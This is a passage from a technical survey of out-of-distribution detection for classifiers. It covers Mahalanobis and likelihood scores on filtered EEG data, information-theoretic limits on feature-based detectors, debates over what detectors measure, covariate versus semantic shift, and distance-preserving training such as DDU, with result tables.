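| Sampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 38.3 | 65.4 | 64.0 | 98.9 |
| All channels shuffled | 52.6 | 77.5 | 79.9 | 94.2 |
| Different reference electrode (Cz) | 51.7 | 85.1 | 92.5 | 99.8 |
| Frequencies below 2 Hz filtered out | 51.4 | 34.8 | 26.3 | 60.4 |
| Frequencies below 8 Hz filtered out | 44.6 | 28.5 | 15.3 | 87.2 |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz filtered out | 51.1 | 54.1 | 51.9 | 99.0 |

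On TUAB, the Mahalanobis score was the best of the five classifier-based scores for every change of sampling rate, channel order or reference. But it was worse than chance under high-pass filtering, which removes low frequencies, and it got worse as the filter got stronger. SITN beat it in every condition on both datasets.

Bomatter and Gouk do not explain the failure, but the geometry of the score suggests a possible cause. After whitening, a clean input with $d$ features has an average squared distance of about $d$ from its class mean. Suppose filtering multiplies every offset from the mean by $s$ and also shifts all inputs by a vector $b$. If the offsets average zero, the average squared distance becomes

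$$s^2 d + \|b\|^2$$

With 64 features, $s = 0.5$ and $\|b\|^2 = 20$, the average falls from 64 to 36. The filtered inputs have moved away from the clean ones as a group, but each tends to lie closer to its class mean. This could happen in an EEG because low frequencies carry much of the signal's power, and removing them may make the features vary less from one segment to the next.

The generative model shows a similar pattern. Its likelihood tended to be higher for segments without frequencies below 8 Hz than for clean ones, giving an AUROC of 36.7% on TUAB. Completely flat segments had the highest likelihood. A typicality test, which also rejects likelihoods that are too high, reached only 54.6%, so adding an upper limit to the score may not be enough. Reversing the score would help detect the filtered segments but would make it fail on segments with changed references.

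### What to re-check on a new kind of data

Several checks need only ID data and knowledge of how the inputs are produced:

- **The feature vector.** Assign held-out inputs to the nearest class mean and compare the accuracy with the classifier's own. A large drop means that the chosen vector or layer represents the classes badly.
- **Likely faults.** Apply each plausible fault, such as a wrong filter or sampling rate, to held-out inputs and compare their scores with those of the clean versions. An AUROC below 50% means that the fault makes inputs look more familiar. The operator then needs another detector or a direct check of the recording settings.
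- **Text length.** If token vectors varied independently, the average of 100 tokens would have a quarter of the variance of an average of 25. Short ID texts could then cause most of the false alarms, so count false alarms separately for short and long texts.
- **Repeated measurements.** Thousands of EEG segments may come from a few dozen people. Bomatter and Gouk put all of a person's segments in the same part of the data. The held-out set for the threshold needs the same separation and enough different people, because segments from one person tend to resemble one another.
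- **The background corpus.** For text generation, compare the variances of the training and background vectors in the same directions. Where the training data vary more, the relative score can favour distant inputs, so compare its decisions with those of the plain score.

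## Errors that a distance between features cannot remove

The repairs in the previous sections change how a detector measures distance between feature vectors, but they cannot restore information that the network has discarded. If an OOD image and an ID image produce the same feature vector, every score computed from that vector is the same for both, so any threshold accepts both or rejects both.

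### How much separation the features can keep

The same argument applies to whole distributions. The total variation distance between two distributions, written $\delta$, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Any set of feature vectors corresponds to a set of inputs, namely all those that the network maps into it. A difference between the feature distributions is therefore also a difference between the input distributions, and

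$$\delta_{\text{features}} \le \delta_{\text{inputs}}$$

This is a case of the data-processing inequality. It limits every detector that uses only the features. At any threshold, the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts exceeds the share of OOD inputs by at most $\delta_{\text{features}}$, so

$$\text{FPR95} \ge 0.95 - \delta_{\text{features}}, \qquad \text{AUROC} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \delta_{\text{features}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_{\text{features}}^2$$

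Suppose a classifier of cats and trucks has learned a single feature, which is 1 if the image shows fur and 0 otherwise. Half the ID images show cats and half show trucks, while 80% of the OOD images show dogs and 20% show ships. A person could separate the two groups perfectly, so $\delta$ is 1 for the images. But fur appears in 50% of ID images and 80% of OOD images, so $\delta$ is only 0.3 for the feature.

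The best possible score ranks images without fur above images with fur and has an AUROC of 65%, counting ties as half. This ranking works only because most of the OOD images have fur. If 80% of them showed ships instead, the same score would have an AUROC of 35%. The Mahalanobis score is the same for both values, because each is the mean of a class, so its AUROC is 50% in either case.

### Unusual features, unsure labels and other distributions

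Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that ordinary classifiers are the wrong starting point for OOD detection. A feature-based score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a softmax-based score measures whether the classifier is unsure of the label. Neither is the probability that the input comes from another distribution.

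The softmax half of the claim is easier to demonstrate. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from more than one class, so uncertain predictions are reasonable for them. In tests by Li and colleagues, softmax-based scores distinguished these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. The opposite error was also common. Over 14 networks and three OOD sets, the MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, so the networks often gave confident predictions for images of classes they had not been trained on.

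Li and colleagues describe two ways feature-based scores can fail. The features may not separate ID from OOD inputs at all, just as having fur does not distinguish cats from dogs. Or they may separate them only in certain directions, which an operator cannot identify without OOD examples.

A ResNet-18 trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 demonstrated the first failure. The network was 95% accurate, but its training task had not required it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and the features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7% at detecting the dogs.

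To measure the same loss in larger networks, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ID and OOD images, then tested it on new images from the same sets. They treat 100% minus the classifier's AUROC as an error that no feature-based detector can remove. Their hardest OOD set came from *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), for which Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky collected images of classes outside the usual thousand ImageNet classes. On this set, the error was above 5% even for ViT-G/14, the largest DINOv2 network.

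The 5% is an estimate, not a strict limit, because a distance can separate features that a linear classifier cannot. Suppose the ID features form tight clusters at −3 and 3, and the OOD features lie at 0. No linear score does better than chance, but the distance to the nearest cluster separates ID from OOD perfectly.

### The best distance depends on the OOD inputs

For the second failure, Li and colleagues computed principal components from the ID and OOD features together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score the highest AUROC. This requires OOD data that a detector would not have in use. Across two ResNets and two ViTs, it raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. On the ViTs, it closed nearly all of the gap to the linear classifier, so most of the avoidable error there came from irrelevant directions.

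For a ViT-S/16, the 32 components that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made the score worse on Textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis score and ViM, which are designed to identify irrelevant directions from ID data alone, brought little or no improvement for the ViTs on ImageNet-OOD.

Li and colleagues also found that a better model of the ID features can be a worse detector. They gradually replaced the fitted covariance of a ResNet-50's features with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into the Euclidean distance. As they did this, the Gaussians fitted the ID features progressively worse, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. Using the identity matrix is not a general remedy either, because the fitted covariance did far better than the Euclidean distance on the tumour images described in the previous section.

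Their one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. ID inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. The score is minus the squared distance to a chosen centre. The table gives the AUROC in percent for this case and for a second case with the OOD mean at −2.

| Centre of the model | OOD mean at 2 | OOD mean at −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the true ID mean | 85.5 | 85.5 |
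| Far below 0 | 92.1 | 7.9 |

A centre far below 0 models the ID data very badly, but it ranks lower values as more in-distribution, which is ideal if the OOD inputs lie above the ID data. If they lie below, it fails almost completely. The true mean does slightly worse when the OOD inputs lie above, but it is safer when the operator does not know where they will be. The example therefore supports the claim that the best distance depends on the OOD data, but it also gives a reason to fit the ID data well.

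Showing the network OOD examples during training solves the problem only for inputs like those examples. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "unknown". The network classified bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice. They concede that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection, because the network learns more varied features. Pre-training does not guarantee that those features will cover every unfamiliar input.

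### Replies to the argument

Improvements in detection are still useful when the features limit how many OOD images can be detected. In Müller and Hein's tests, scaling the features to length one lowered the average FPR95 on NINCO by about 11 points. With a suitable network, an operator detects more OOD images after this change, although some remain undetectable from the features.

Another reply is that the operator often needs to know about unusual features. *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers*, a position paper, argues that detectors measure how much support an input has in the training data, and that a network needs this support to be reliably correct. The paper recommends using detectors to find subtle changes that lower accuracy, instead of new classes. It compares the expected costs per patient of two systems that outline polyps in medical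 images, one with such a detector and one without. The detector lowered the costs by upwards of 40%, although this figure depends on the costs assigned to each error.

Detector scores could also help an operator decide when to stop relying on a network, even if the detector misjudges many single images. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (2025) combines a detector's output with a model of its errors to estimate the network's current accuracy. On five benchmarks, the average error of these estimates was between 0.02 and 0.1.

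Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds to Li and colleagues and shows that some apparent failures come from the test itself. In a test on scanned documents, memos counted as OOD although the training data for both the network and the detectors included them, so treating them as familiar was correct. A detector based on the network's response to small internal changes had an AUROC of 32.6%, and the Mahalanobis score had 55.5%. After Balachandran removed the memos from training and refitted everything, the AUROCs rose to 91.1% and 93.7%.

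However, correcting the test did not remove every failure. In a similar test on newsgroup messages, with one topic properly left out of training, every detector fitted to ID data alone had an AUROC between 51% and 60%. A linear classifier trained with OOD labels reached 88.2%. Balachandran describes this gap as consistent with the one Li and colleagues found. An AUROC near or below 50% is therefore a reason to check the test for mislabelled familiar classes first. If there are none, the features may be the problem.

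### Known classes in an unfamiliar style

The opposite error is to reject an input that the network classifies correctly. A network trained on photographs may recognise a pencil drawing of a dog even though the drawing's features lie far from those of any photograph. Researchers call this change in appearance a covariate shift and the arrival of a new class a semantic shift.

In the four-point example, (2, 3) could be such a drawing, since its class is almost certain but the plain Mahalanobis score rejects it. An object from a new class could also have the features (2, 3), and then rejecting it would be correct. Both inputs would have the same distance, so a distance alone cannot distinguish them.

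Yang and colleagues tested modern detectors on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of known classes, and on ImageNet-OOD, which contains images of new classes. The detectors flagged the renditions more readily than the new classes, even when both were about equally far from ImageNet in appearance.

Yang and colleagues also scored a single image before and after a modest change in its appearance. Before the change, three detectors scored it higher than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. After the change, the energy score placed it above only 83.7% of them and ViM above only 61.6%, although its class and the network's prediction stayed the same. They report that when detectors have to accept images whose label has not changed, complex detectors do no better than the MSP, and some do worse.

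By contrast, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) found that differences in appearance had little effect. It sorted subsets of the larger ImageNet by how far they differed from the ID images in content and in appearance, and most detectors gained nearly 40% in AUROC between the smallest and largest differences in content. Differences in test design may explain the conflicting results. A change of style may add little to the score of an image that already belongs to a new class, whereas the renditions in ImageNet-R differ from the training data only in style.

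Whether rejecting a drawing is an error depends on how OOD is defined. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) distinguishes studies that count all such inputs as ID, studies that count them all as OOD, and studies that decide input by input. In *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) base the decision on whether the given network classifies the input correctly.

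Suppose a network classifies 700 of 1,000 drawings correctly, and a detector rejects 60% of both the correctly classified and the misclassified drawings. This is a 60% detection rate if all the drawings count as OOD, and a 60% false-alarm rate if they all count as ID. If the goal is instead to reject the network's errors, the detector catches 180 of the 300 errors but also discards 420 of the 700 correct answers, which is no better than rejecting drawings at random.

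An operator who mainly wants to avoid wrong labels should use the last of these measures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* recommends it for all runtime monitors and warns that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety. However, an alarm for a dirty lens or a misconfigured scanner can be useful even while the labels are still correct, because it gives the operator time to fix the device.

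### Training that keeps distances

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps OOD inputs to the same region of feature space as ID inputs. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) points out that networks with and without collapse can have the same test accuracy. To counter collapse, one can train the network to keep different inputs apart.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, addressed the problem with a method they call DDU. It aims for a feature extractor $f$ that satisfies a bi-Lipschitz condition,

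$$K_L\, d(x_1, x_2) \le d\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big) \le K_U\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

for any two inputs, with $K_L$ above zero. The lower bound prevents different inputs from sharing a feature vector, and the upper bound prevents tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

DDU encourages this with residual connections and spectral normalisation. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes $x + g(x)$. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector. If $g$ multiplies distances by at most $c < 1$, the block multiplies them by at least $1-c$ and at most $1+c$.

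The guarantee is weak in practice. With a limit of $c = 0.5$, ten blocks could still shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses a limit of 3.0, at which the lower bound no longer applies. No continuous function can map all possible images with thousands of pixel values one-to-one to a few hundred features. The condition can therefore hold at most for a restricted set of images, so the evidence for DDU has to come from experiments.

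After training, DDU fits one Gaussian per class to the features. Unlike Lee and colleagues, Mukhoti and colleagues gave each class its own covariance matrix. They scored each input by its density under the whole mixture, and used the softmax separately to identify ID inputs with ambiguous labels. DDU needs no OOD examples, but it is post-hoc only if the network was already trained this way.

The table gives the AUROC in percent for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs. SNGP also uses spectral normalisation but replaces the softmax layer with a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The ensemble averages the probabilities of five separately trained networks.

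| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Energy | 94.6 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| DDU | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |

DDU matched the ensemble with roughly a fifth of the compute. But these results do not show how much preserving distances contributed, because no other method in the table fits Gaussians to the features.

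A second test used ImageNet-O, a set of images from outside the ImageNet classes. The ensemble column uses the disagreement among three networks.

| Network | Softmax entropy | Energy | DDU | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 50.7 | 53.9 | 59.4 | 55.5 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 50.4 | 54.9 | 63.2 | 58.0 |
| VGG-16 | 50.5 | 51.2 | 51.7 | 56.6 |

The Gaussian density was almost useless on VGG-16, which has no residual connections. Mukhoti and colleagues take this as support for the bi-Lipschitz condition, but the networks also differ in other ways. Even the best result, 63.2%, leaves most of the problem unsolved.

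*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) confirmed that the constraints reduce feature collapse, but found that residual connections account for most of the reduction. Results on coloured digits got worse when the network had to keep colour, which is irrelevant to recognising digits. A network that preserves every difference also preserves differences of style, so it may avoid one of the two errors in this section but make the other more often.

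The condition also depends on how one measures distance between inputs. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that spectral normalisation corresponds to Euclidean distance, which may be a poor choice for images. A photograph of a cat can be closer in pixel values to one of a dog on the same sofa than to one of the same cat in different light.

*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) drops the constraint because it holds that a small upper bound draws features together and increases collapse. That argument is incomplete for a Mahalanobis distance. Dividing every feature by ten makes the upper bound ten times smaller, but the covariance shrinks to match, so all the distances stay the same.

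Other successors to DDU still use Gaussians. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) combines spectral normalisation and a Gaussian feature density with a classifier that outputs a distribution over class probabilities. *Probabilistic Skip Connections* fits the Gaussians to intermediate layers, after reducing the number of features. DDU remains available in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods.

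### Deliberately altered inputs

*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) showed that deliberately altered inputs can defeat near-OOD detectors, including the Mahalanobis score. The score should therefore not be the only safeguard against an adversary.
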